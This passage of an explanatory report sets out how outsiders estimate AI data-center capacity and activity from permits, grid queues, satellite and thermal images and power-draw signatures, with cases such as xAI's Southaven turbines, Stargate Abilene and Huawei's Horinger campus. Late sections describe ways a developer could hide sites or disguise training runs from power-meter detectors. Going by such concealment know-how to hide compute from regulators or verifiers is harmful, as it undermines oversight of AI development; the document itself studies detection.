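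xAI then installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Mississippi required no air permit for mobile generators that ran for less than a year, and its regulator counted turbines on flatbed trailers as mobile. xAI started with 18 in August 2025. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* gives the later counts as 27 in January 2026 (xAI's own figure), 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that the company did not have to tell the state before adding more.

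Counting turbines is a poor way to estimate their total capacity. The first 27 had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. At that average, 69 turbines would total 1,265 MW, but the actual total was about 1,775 MW because the 42 that xAI added in 2026 averaged about 30 MW. Those 42 had over four times the capacity of the grid supply planned for Colossus 1, and they arrived in about seven months without a permit application.

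Turbine capacity can also differ from load. Mississippi has permitted 41 permanent turbines on the site with a capacity of about 1,200 MW, a third less than the temporary fleet's 1,775 MW. xAI may expect to get more power from the grid by the time the permanent turbines are running, or the temporary fleet may include many spares. An analyst who took 1,775 MW as Colossus 2's consumption would probably overestimate it.

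In July 2026 the state and the company agreed on a timetable, ending in July 2027, for retiring the temporary turbines. It let 13 of them run past their one-year limit because the permanent plant was late. The timetable is more useful to an observer than most permits because it gives removal dates for particular machines. But turbines removed from one site may just be moved to another. According to a law center attorney, the extra turbines at Colossus 1 disappeared at around the time similar ones began to appear in Southaven.

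The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary in April 2026 for running a power plant without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and tried to end the case, but Judge Debra Brown refused to allow this on October 19 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes her finding that the plant's turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She has not yet ruled on the request for an order to stop the turbines. On November 30 the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

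If Brown's reading stands, a company in Mississippi would have to apply for a permit before installing such a fleet, and the application would give the number and size of the turbines. The state regulator has so far replied that it is not a party to the case and that the ruling does not bind it.

Southaven also shows that a missing permit is weak evidence that no construction is under way. In July 2026 state officials learned in a meeting with xAI's subsidiary that it had already begun building on about 30 acres without the permits that control polluted runoff. Work at the data center site seemed to have started around the beginning of the year, and the property's last such permit had expired in 2023, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. An observer watching only for a new permit would have been about half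 a year behind, as the state was. The company told investors in October that fines might reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that is 244 days of violations, or about four months if the two notices it received covered the same period.

### Why connection queues are too long

A company that wants a large amount of power applies to the local utility or grid operator, which must study whether the grid can supply it safely. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) says the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, sets and enforces the process for this study. Requests waiting for study or construction form a queue. Analysts like queues because they show planned demand in megawatts far in advance, but most queues include much more capacity than anyone will build.

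In August 2026 the Texas queue held about 474 GW of grid connection requests, and the state paused it pending an audit. Peak demand on the Texas grid in 2023 was about 85 GW. If the whole queue were AI data centers, building them would cost about $14 trillion at Epoch's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. That is nearly half of annual US economic output.

Duplicate requests explain part of the excess in grid connection queues. A developer that needs one site has good reason to apply in several places and keep whichever can connect first. xAI reportedly considered eight locations before it chose Memphis. If it had requested 300 MW at each, the queues would have shown 2.4 GW for one 300 MW project. Other requests come from speculators who secure land and a place in the queue, hoping to sell both to a developer, and who may never find a buyer.

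Texas had already tried to discourage speculative connection requests through Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025 and covers new loads of 75 MW or more. It provides for a study fee of at least $100,000, evidence that the applicant controls the land, and disclosure to the utility of similar requests elsewhere in the state that might lead the applicant to withdraw. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data center, so the land and disclosure requirements should deter more of these requests. A utility can also use the disclosures to estimate how much of the requested load will be withdrawn, but a rival developer who sees only the total lacks the information to make that adjustment.

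In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider a common procedure for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. Uniform requests would be easier to compare across states, but they would help outsiders only if the applicant and location were public. The procedure would not cover most of the Texas grid, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

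Even a project that gets through the queue may be delayed or canceled. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cites reporting by Bloomberg and Ed Zitron that companies were delaying or canceling roughly half of the US data centers due to open, partly because of shortages of electrical components. The figure is secondhand and combines delays with cancellations, which have very different effects on a rival's future capacity. Political decisions also affect applications. New York's governor ordered a statewide pause on new large data centers in July 2026, so a fall in applications there would not be evidence that any AI company had decided to slow down.

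An analyst should give a grid connection request more weight the more the applicant has spent on the project. xAI's request for a second 150 MW was credible by May 2025 because the company already took 150 MW at the same address and a substation was under construction. A request for 1 GW from an unnamed company with no land or building permit should count for very little.

### Hiding a site, and what gives it away

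Companies commonly file through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. The owner of record of the Southaven power plant, for example, is MZX Tech LLC. Tracing a subsidiary to its parent takes some patience, but there are usually several ways to do it. County land records show who owns each parcel, state company registers often list officers and addresses, and permit applications carry signatures. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, had to connect MZX Tech to X.AI Corp. to send its notice of intent to sue, in which it treats the two as one operator. A shared registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for a company, is weak evidence by itself. The agent listed in that notice for SpaceX, xAI's parent, is a commercial service that represents many unrelated companies.

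Nondisclosure agreements with local officials mainly delay the news. William Jerome, an alderman in Southaven, signed one a few days before xAI's project became public, and it barred him from discussing the project until the company announced it. Such agreements can keep a project out of the local newspaper during the months when a rival would most want to know about it. They do not remove documents from a state regulator's files, and a large site eventually needs permits from officials who have not signed an agreement.

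A company can ask a regulator to withhold equipment details as trade secrets, but the Clean Air Act does not protect emissions data in this way, so emissions can be used to estimate a plant's generating capacity. The NAACP's complaint estimated that the first 27 Southaven turbines, with 495 MW of capacity, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. A later motion gave a figure of 2,508 tons for 33 turbines, which at the same rate implies about 730 MW. The first 27 turbines plus six of the later 30 MW machines would have about 680 MW, so the estimate is off by less than a tenth. This method only works between turbines with similar pollution controls. Newer controls can cut emissions several times over, which would make the capacity estimate much too low.

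The utility's records in Memphis didn't show the site's full power use because some of the power was generated on site. This may become more common while grid connections are slow, but a plant's fuel supply leaves other traces. MLGW's fact sheet on Colossus 1 noted that the gas would come through an existing 16-inch main and that xAI could not take more than its contracted quantity. A simple gas turbine burns very roughly 10 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas for each megawatt-hour, so a contract for 24,000 million BTU a day would support about 100 MW. Few outsiders will see such a contract, but they may see a new pipeline, and neighbors will hear the turbines. In Southaven, residents' complaints and lawsuits have produced some of the best public evidence about the site.

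Even complete and accurate permits don't show who rents the chips. The permits in Memphis and Southaven name only xAI or its subsidiary, but SpaceX disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

### Outside the United States

Epoch AI notes that how permits are published varies between local governments within the United States and even more between countries. Ireland is among the more open countries. Local authorities keep registers of planning applications, the national planning body publishes its decisions, and the Irish environmental agency licenses large industrial emissions. The grid operator and the energy regulator publish papers on connection policy, and people can request much of the rest under a freedom of information law. The European Union also requires data centers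 with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their capacity and energy use every year to a central database. Regulators can look up a particular site in it, but the public, including competitors, sees only totals.

In the Gulf, outsiders rely more on what companies choose to announce. Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, and images confirmed this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier, and judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. A forecast of regional computing capacity that used the first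 date would have been more than a year early.

In China, local governments post investment approvals and public bodies post tenders, some of which specify equipment. In 2025 Bloomberg reporters used such documents to find plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips at data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, even though US rules barred the sale of those chips to China. The documents showed that companies intended to install the chips, but not whether they could obtain them. Such documents are easy to take down, so an analyst should save a copy of anything useful on the day it appears.

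## Estimating a site's computing capacity from satellite images

Satellite images show how much of its permitted project a company has built. They don't show the chips, but the cooling equipment is usually outdoors. An analyst can count and measure this equipment to estimate how much power the site's computers can draw, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips.

Epoch AI gives the most detailed public account of this method. Its database covers 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometers. These buildings may not be networked together, so an analyst cannot assume that a single training run could use the whole site.

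### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or someone else's database, and then examines satellite images. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Epoch AI finds some sites by accident, as when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

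The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone can reveal a data center without some idea of where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. That seems right for a search of a whole country, but the Mississippi search suggests that knowing the county can be enough to find one.

From above, a data center is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so are many warehouses and factories. Epoch looks for three features in combination:

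- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators are boxes without fans, standing in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables in the United States. In China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside a building.

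If only trucks and loading areas surround a large building, it is probably a warehouse. A visible substation can also mislead, since it may serve a factory next door.

Satellite images vary widely in detail and price. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide frequent, free images, but each pixel covers 10 meters on the ground, which is enough to see only larger changes such as land clearing and new roofs. Recognizing generators takes pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and counting the fans on a chiller takes about 30 centimeters. A recent commercial image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, a negligible expense for a rival AI company but a burden for academics. It makes sense to follow construction in the free images and buy a sharper one once the cooling equipment is installed.

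### From fans to megawatts

Two kinds of cooling equipment are common. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant and has many small ones. (Each chiller at OpenAI's Abilene site has 24.) Epoch collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products and fitted a separate statistical model to each kind. From the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit, the model estimates how much heat the unit can remove. Two formulas follow:

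$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{Total facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

The cooling overhead is a little more than one because the cooling equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE, the ratio used earlier to interpret permits, accounts for the power used by everything other than computing, including the cooling equipment.

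One building at Google's Omaha data center has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives 210.5 MW for these towers, or about 30 MW per tower, which is within 1% of the figure calculated from the permit's water flow.

This result supports the cooling model, but it does not show how much computing equipment the building holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, so the towers could remove more than two and a half times as much heat as the computers would produce at that power. The entry does not include a reason for the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser equipment, or the towers' rating may assume favorable conditions. An analyst who treated either the 210.5 MW or the permit's figure as IT power would overestimate the building by the same factor, because both figures measure the towers' cooling capacity.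 Cooling capacity is best read as an upper limit on IT power.

### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to chips, Epoch divides the IT power by the power each chip accounts for:

$$\text{Number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times 1.74}$$

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the power drawn by hardware other than the chip. The chip's server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network hardware, and computing equipment outside the AI servers adds about 14%. Epoch derived the combined factor from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips.

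Stargate Abilene in Texas, a site with eight buildings, has racks of this kind. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch has six estimates of the total power of one building. Some come from direct reports of capacity, others from the cooling and chip models, and they range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Crusoe is not a hyperscaler, so the default peak PUE is 1.4, and the IT power comes to 147 ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW. Nvidia's data sheet gives each chip a maximum power of 1,200 watts, so

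$$\frac{105{,}000{,}000}{1{,}200 \times 1.74} \approx 50{,}300 \text{ chips}.$$

The data sheet also lists about 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the advertised speed. Most large training runs don't use it, as far as Epoch knows. The usable speed is therefore 5,000 trillion, or 2.53 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so the building has about 127,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reaches the same total from 103 MW and about 50,000 chips. The lowest and highest of the six power estimates would give 120,000 and 164,000 H100e.

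Ambiguous terms can cause bigger errors than the calculations. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two AI chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch's experience, companies usually mean individual chips.

Oracle later gave investors a figure that supports the estimate. It said on a September 2026 earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them, or exactly 103 MW each. Crusoe had reported the same figure earlier, so both companies may be quoting one design document, but Oracle is unlikely to have given a wrong figure on an earnings call.

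The eight buildings together have 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e. At 40% utilization, they could perform about 3×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The site might still be too small for the largest runs of the near future. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years if the trend held.

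### Guessing the chip

At Abilene, the companies disclosed which chips they were installing. Elsewhere, Epoch usually has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Guessing the wrong chip can make the estimate far too high or too low, because chips differ greatly in how much computing they do per watt. The table compares six sites in Epoch AI's database. The figures for the two Chinese sites come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*.

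| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

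New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the most power of any site in the database but ranks third in computing capacity. Capacity per megawatt depends on the chip's generation as well as its maker. Omaha's first building opened in 2024 with 79 MW and an estimated 40,000 H100e, and its third opened in mid-2026 with the same power and about 111,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At those rates, computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites doubles about every two years.

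Because the chip type comes from ownership records, the image and the sales data are not fully independent evidence. For example, Epoch estimates xAI's chip count from images and documents of xAI's data centers, so agreement about xAI between Epoch's ownership and data center databases doesn't confirm either estimate. When Epoch analyzes a site, it takes care to use only the independent parts of its ownership data.

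### How large the errors are

In two cases Epoch learned a site's actual cooling capacity, and its model's estimates were almost exact. In others it had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch had tuned it on the same data. Manufacturers' specifications show that errors could be much larger, because a unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on operating conditions.

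For a new site, Epoch estimates that its figure for IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the figure is 100 MW, the true value would be between 71 and 140 MW, with one site in five falling outside that range. Computing capacity is more uncertain than power because it also depends on which chips the site uses.

Misidentifying the equipment can lead to far worse errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was much too high for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which use dry air and remove much less heat for their size. Checking an estimate against floor area can catch an error this large, even though floor area is a poor way to estimate power, as the Southaven warehouse showed.

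Epoch's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside to count but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Analysts have to estimate the capacity of these buildings from permits, generators, substations and whatever Amazon discloses. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

Epoch AI argues that massive chillers are hard to hide, which is true of most current designs. But a developer trying to hide a site's capacity could pay for a design that keeps the cooling out of sight, as Amazon's buildings do. The heat would still have to leave the building, and the substation and generators would remain visible. A large substation beside a building with no apparent cooling would be a good reason to order a thermal image.

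A simpler way to escape attention is to build smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that sites using less than 100 MW are harder for it to find and can together use a lot of power. One such site may be enough for a large run. With GB200s, 90 MW of IT power would support about 109,000 H100e, slightly more than the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 3×10^26 FLOP run.

Epoch AI estimates that it has located 46% of the world's working AI compute. In September 2026 it put its coverage at 44% with 86 sites, so the next ten sites added about two percentage points. Much of the remaining compute is probably not hidden, because Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. Still, an analyst who finds no suitable site for a rival's run in this database has searched only about half of the world's capacity.

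### Checking what companies announce

Images are most informative during construction, when the changes are large and slow enough to follow. The Federation of American Scientists used them to show that Khazna had declared the "steel structures" in Ajman complete months before they were. Two fenced construction yards were visible there in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project, though nothing about them suggested a data center. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it, which a sharper image later showed to be the beginning of a road.

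According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", though that reading seems charitable. By mid-November 2025 the builders had made good progress on the roof, but the first promised opening date had passed. There was reason to doubt that date even without images, because Khazna had promised to finish in 15 months and most data centers take 18 to 30.

According to the study, construction usually proceeds from clearing to foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding, then cooling equipment and substations, and finally testing. An analyst can use this order to judge how far along a site is. The foundations are especially worth examining because they sometimes show where the rows of racks will stand, and archived images can still show them after the roof has gone on. Images can also show that construction has halted. Epoch AI found that work on the second phase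 of Fairwater paused in January 2025 and concluded that Microsoft would finish it later than planned.

Once the roof and chillers are in place, the remaining work is indoors. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, but Epoch AI noticed fewer parked cars there than at the first two. In April, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch therefore estimated that the third and fourth opened in late May. That estimate was probably too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still offline in June.

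The date for Abilene's last two buildings is even less well supported. Epoch judged that building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as building 3 had in September 2025. It estimated seven months between that point and building 3's opening, so it expected building 8 to open in early November. But Epoch's later estimate for building 3 puts the gap at eight months, and Cleanview's report implies an even longer one. About a quarter of the site's million H100e may therefore have come into use a few weeks or more after the date in the database.

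In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still verify construction independently and support broad estimates of capacity.

Epoch AI's later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power capacity from satellite images, but right that the images don't show which chips a site has. An error of a factor of 1.4 in capacity is tolerable for someone who wants to know whether a rival could carry out a very large run. But no image of Abilene would have revealed that it had GB200s. The chillers also don't show how much power a site actually uses, which Epoch AI says typically averages 60% to 80% of capacity.

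### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei, a Chinese company that designs its own AI chips, has a large data center campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. It is a good test of the method because outsiders have fewer documents about it than about Abilene. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for Epoch in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using satellite images and public sources. Of the campus's three zones, only the western and southern ones have the dense cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch leaves out the northern one. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the view that much of the campus is for AI.

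Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that the campus has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this covers four buildings, three of them already operating, and that Epoch checked the result by estimating 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The highest figure is about a third above the lowest, a spread similar to Abilene's, even though Epoch could not use American permits here.

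Only about 76% of the racks across the wider Horinger development are reportedly occupied, which an analyst could not tell from counting cooling units alone. Epoch AI reduces each building's capacity accordingly. That would bring 286 MW down to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch lists for all four buildings once the last one opens. With three buildings running, the campus has 170 MW.

Epoch then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips the site had, allowing for a delay before installation. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e, or about 7% of Colossus 2. This estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. If the same 170 MW powered Nvidia GB200s, the formula used for Abilene would give about 81,000 chips and 206,000 H100e, two and a half times as much, and the buildings could look the same from above. Huawei has a strong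 incentive to install its own chips, so assuming that it did is probably safe at Horinger. The same assumption would be riskier at a site whose owner buys chips from others and might have obtained smuggled ones.

The images also helped Epoch decide when each building began operating. Many satellites record the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so anything that moves leaves colored smears. Epoch saw such smears on some of the first building's cooling fans in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapor above that building's towers but none above building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May the fans on building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch counted it as operational. The best evidence for building 2 was a local government notice that it had passed a completion filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch allowed three months to install servers,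 so it expects the building to open in late December.

### Why images rarely identify the user

Because companies reuse their designs, a satellite image can sometimes identify a building's owner. It is much less likely to identify a tenant, because renting the chips to someone else doesn't change how the building looks from above. Epoch AI can name OpenAI as the user of Abilene because the companies involved have said so. For Omaha, it names Google DeepMind but labels this "speculative". For Ulanqab, a site run by the data center company VNET, it says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, possibly owns and uses the chips.

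Rental arrangements for individual sites are often secret. Several customers may share a building, or one customer may run many unrelated jobs there. An analyst with a perfect image of Colossus 2 might correctly estimate that it holds 1.1 million H100e but credit all of them to SpaceXAI and miss Anthropic's share.

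## Power draw and heat as signs of activity

The cooling equipment shows how much power a finished site could use, but not whether the site is running or training a model. A thermal image of the site's waste heat can often show from a distance that it is running. Recognizing training is much harder. Large runs make a site's power draw swing in a distinctive way, but an observer needs a fast meter on the site's supply or sensors inside the building to see the pattern, and a rival normally has neither.

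### Why training makes the load swing

The repeating cycle of pretraining shows in the chips' power draw. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, and its draw may fall almost to idle while it combines its results with those of the other chips. Thousands of chips do this in step, so the whole building's load rises and falls with them.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. The researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, so they had measurements that outsiders seldom see. Power draw during training swings about once a second or once every few tens of seconds, depending on the job. In extreme cases, a single data center's draw swings by tens of megawatts. Most of the variation in the published readings was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz).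 Power draw also dips when the software saves a copy of the model, and a failure can leave every chip on the run waiting until the software restarts it.

The 50,000 chips in one building at Stargate Abilene have a maximum power of 1,200 watts each, or 60 MW together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which the draw falls by about 30% each time the chips exchange results. By this rough calculation, the load would swing by 18 MW about once a second if every chip in the building worked on one run.

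Inference has no such common rhythm. Requests arrive at different moments, and each group of chips serves its own customers. The fluctuations of independent groups partly cancel, so the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of groups. Suppose the 72 chips in each Abilene rack moved together but the racks did not. The building has about 700 racks, each swinging by 26 kilowatts, so the total would be

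$$\sqrt{700} \times 26 \text{ kW} \approx 0.7 \text{ MW},$$

or about one twenty-fifth of the swing from a single run.

Over longer periods, the power drawn by inference follows customer demand and usually falls at night, while a training run draws about the same power until it ends or fails. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements in which training came within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power, because all the power peaks coincided, while inference left about 21% unused. A load that stays flat day and night is still only weak evidence of training, since a company can fill the quiet hours with other work.

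### Heat seen from outside

SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with pixels 3.5 meters wide, according to the image marketplace UP42's *SatVu*. These pixels are narrower than the 5.5-meter fans at Google's Omaha site, so the images should show which rows of cooling equipment are warm. Free thermal images from Landsat 8 and 9 have pixels about 100 meters wide. xAI's warehouse in Southaven would fill seven or eight of those pixels, enough to notice a hot building but not to tell its parts apart.

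It is less clear how often a buyer can get an image of a particular site. UP42 advertises daily images anywhere in the world, which seems optimistic for a company with so few satellites. Clouds also block thermal cameras. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023 (eoPortal, *HotSat / SatVu*), and its second launched in March 2026 (Payload, *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*). An analyst could not have used SatVu's own satellites to compare a site's heat month by month through 2024 and 2025.

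The best-known public example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) published in December 2025 and described as revealing "near-real-time activity". But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that the image came from HotSat-1, so it was about two years old when SatVu released it. The image does show that heat from cooling systems and substations is visible from orbit. The method's main limit is that a site can give off plenty of heat without doing any AI work, as this mine did.

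UP42's catalog includes a newer HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company can detect when a site "goes live". Because this is a vendor's claim, a buyer should ask for a test on buildings whose opening dates are known. If the method works, it would help with cases like Abilene's third and fourth buildings, where Epoch AI had to rely partly on the number of parked cars.

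A thermal image measures surface temperature, not the amount of heat leaving the surface. An evaporative cooling tower, for example, can stay fairly cool while it removes a lot of heat. Sunlight warms even an empty building's roof, so night images are easier to interpret. It is safest to compare similar buildings in one image, or images of the same building in similar weather. Even a perfect image could not show the second-by-second changes in power draw during training, because the cooling water and the mass of the equipment smooth out the resulting changes in temperature.

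Gas turbines are easier to check. Their exhaust is several hundred degrees Celsius, so a thermal camera on a drone or small plane should show which ones are running. That would have been useful in Southaven, where some of the temporary turbines may have been spares. A count of hot exhausts would give only an upper limit on output, because a turbine can run at part load. Flights over or near a site are subject to aviation and privacy law.

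### Disturbances on the grid

Power swings of this size affect the grid beyond the data center. Grid operators worry most about resonance, in which a load that rises and falls at the natural frequency of a power line or generator causes growing oscillations. Choukse and colleagues describe a case from January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. A synchronized training job could cause a larger oscillation.

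The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads on May 4, 2026. NERC had observed large drops and oscillations in demand within seconds, too fast for operators to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*. E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* reports NERC's concern that when one phase of training ends, a large data center's demand may suddenly fall by 300 MW and then climb back just as fast.

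The largest drops are poor evidence of training, however, because data centers disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage dips, whatever workload they are running. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load left the grid in seconds. An engineer at the Texas grid operator listed similar cases in slides published by CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of grid engineers. In two of them, several data centers in the Virginia utility Dominion's area disconnected at once, each time removing about 1,500 MW of demand. The slides also list an oscillation caused by computing load in Texas and another in Dominion's area. These oscillations are closer to what an observer would look for.

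In principle, a neighbor could record the effects of a training run's power swings on the local grid. NVIDIA writes that sudden changes in a data center's load can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers. The voltage at a nearby socket might therefore show traces of a run's power swings, mixed with the effects of factories and other data centers in the area. Frequency is less useful for finding the source because it is nearly the same across a connected grid. No published study appears to have distinguished training from inference at a real site using measurements taken outside it.

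Grid operators have better instruments and can question their customers, but until recently few paid attention to computing loads such as AI training. NERC (2026) found that the organizations it oversees generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks from these loads. Its May alert also covers instrumentation, so grid operators may soon keep more detailed records. A rival would not normally see these records, though a government could demand them.

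### At the utility meter

The site's owner and its utility can read the main meter, and a regulator may be able to require the data. Ordinary readings are too infrequent to identify training. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare planned with actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute average hides about 900 one-second cycles in power draw. Such data can show that a building's load rose from 10 MW to 100 MW on a certain day, but not what the chips started doing.

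Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center to work out what a faster meter could detect. Either one large training run or inference made up 90% of the computing load, with several smaller training jobs in the background. Their method splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the readings in each piece vary at each frequency. It then looks for a single strong frequency that persists across pieces and drifts only slowly.

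The pace can drift because a training run goes only as fast as its slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested network link changes it. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of simulated runs when the pace was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The tracking method detected at least 96% even with a very large drift, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one reading a second, it detected only a third of the runs.

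A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the results over each day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective one escaped detection for a full day in 13% of cases, but in a small experiment it needed 93% more compute to train a model equally well. A developer might accept using that much extra compute for a small run, but probably not for one that already occupied most of its chips.

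The results are encouraging, but every power trace was simulated. The model of power use during training is based on published measurements, while the researchers built the inference model themselves and did not check it against real data. Other machinery can also have a regular cycle. Some inference, such as processing large batches of documents, may resemble training closely enough to set off the detector.

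A meter also records total energy, which might seem to limit how much hidden computing a site could do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the limit is weak. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter shows. If the operator has declared a certain amount of work, the largest hidden amount that the energy total cannot rule out is

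$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) \times C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except calculation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time not used by the declared work.

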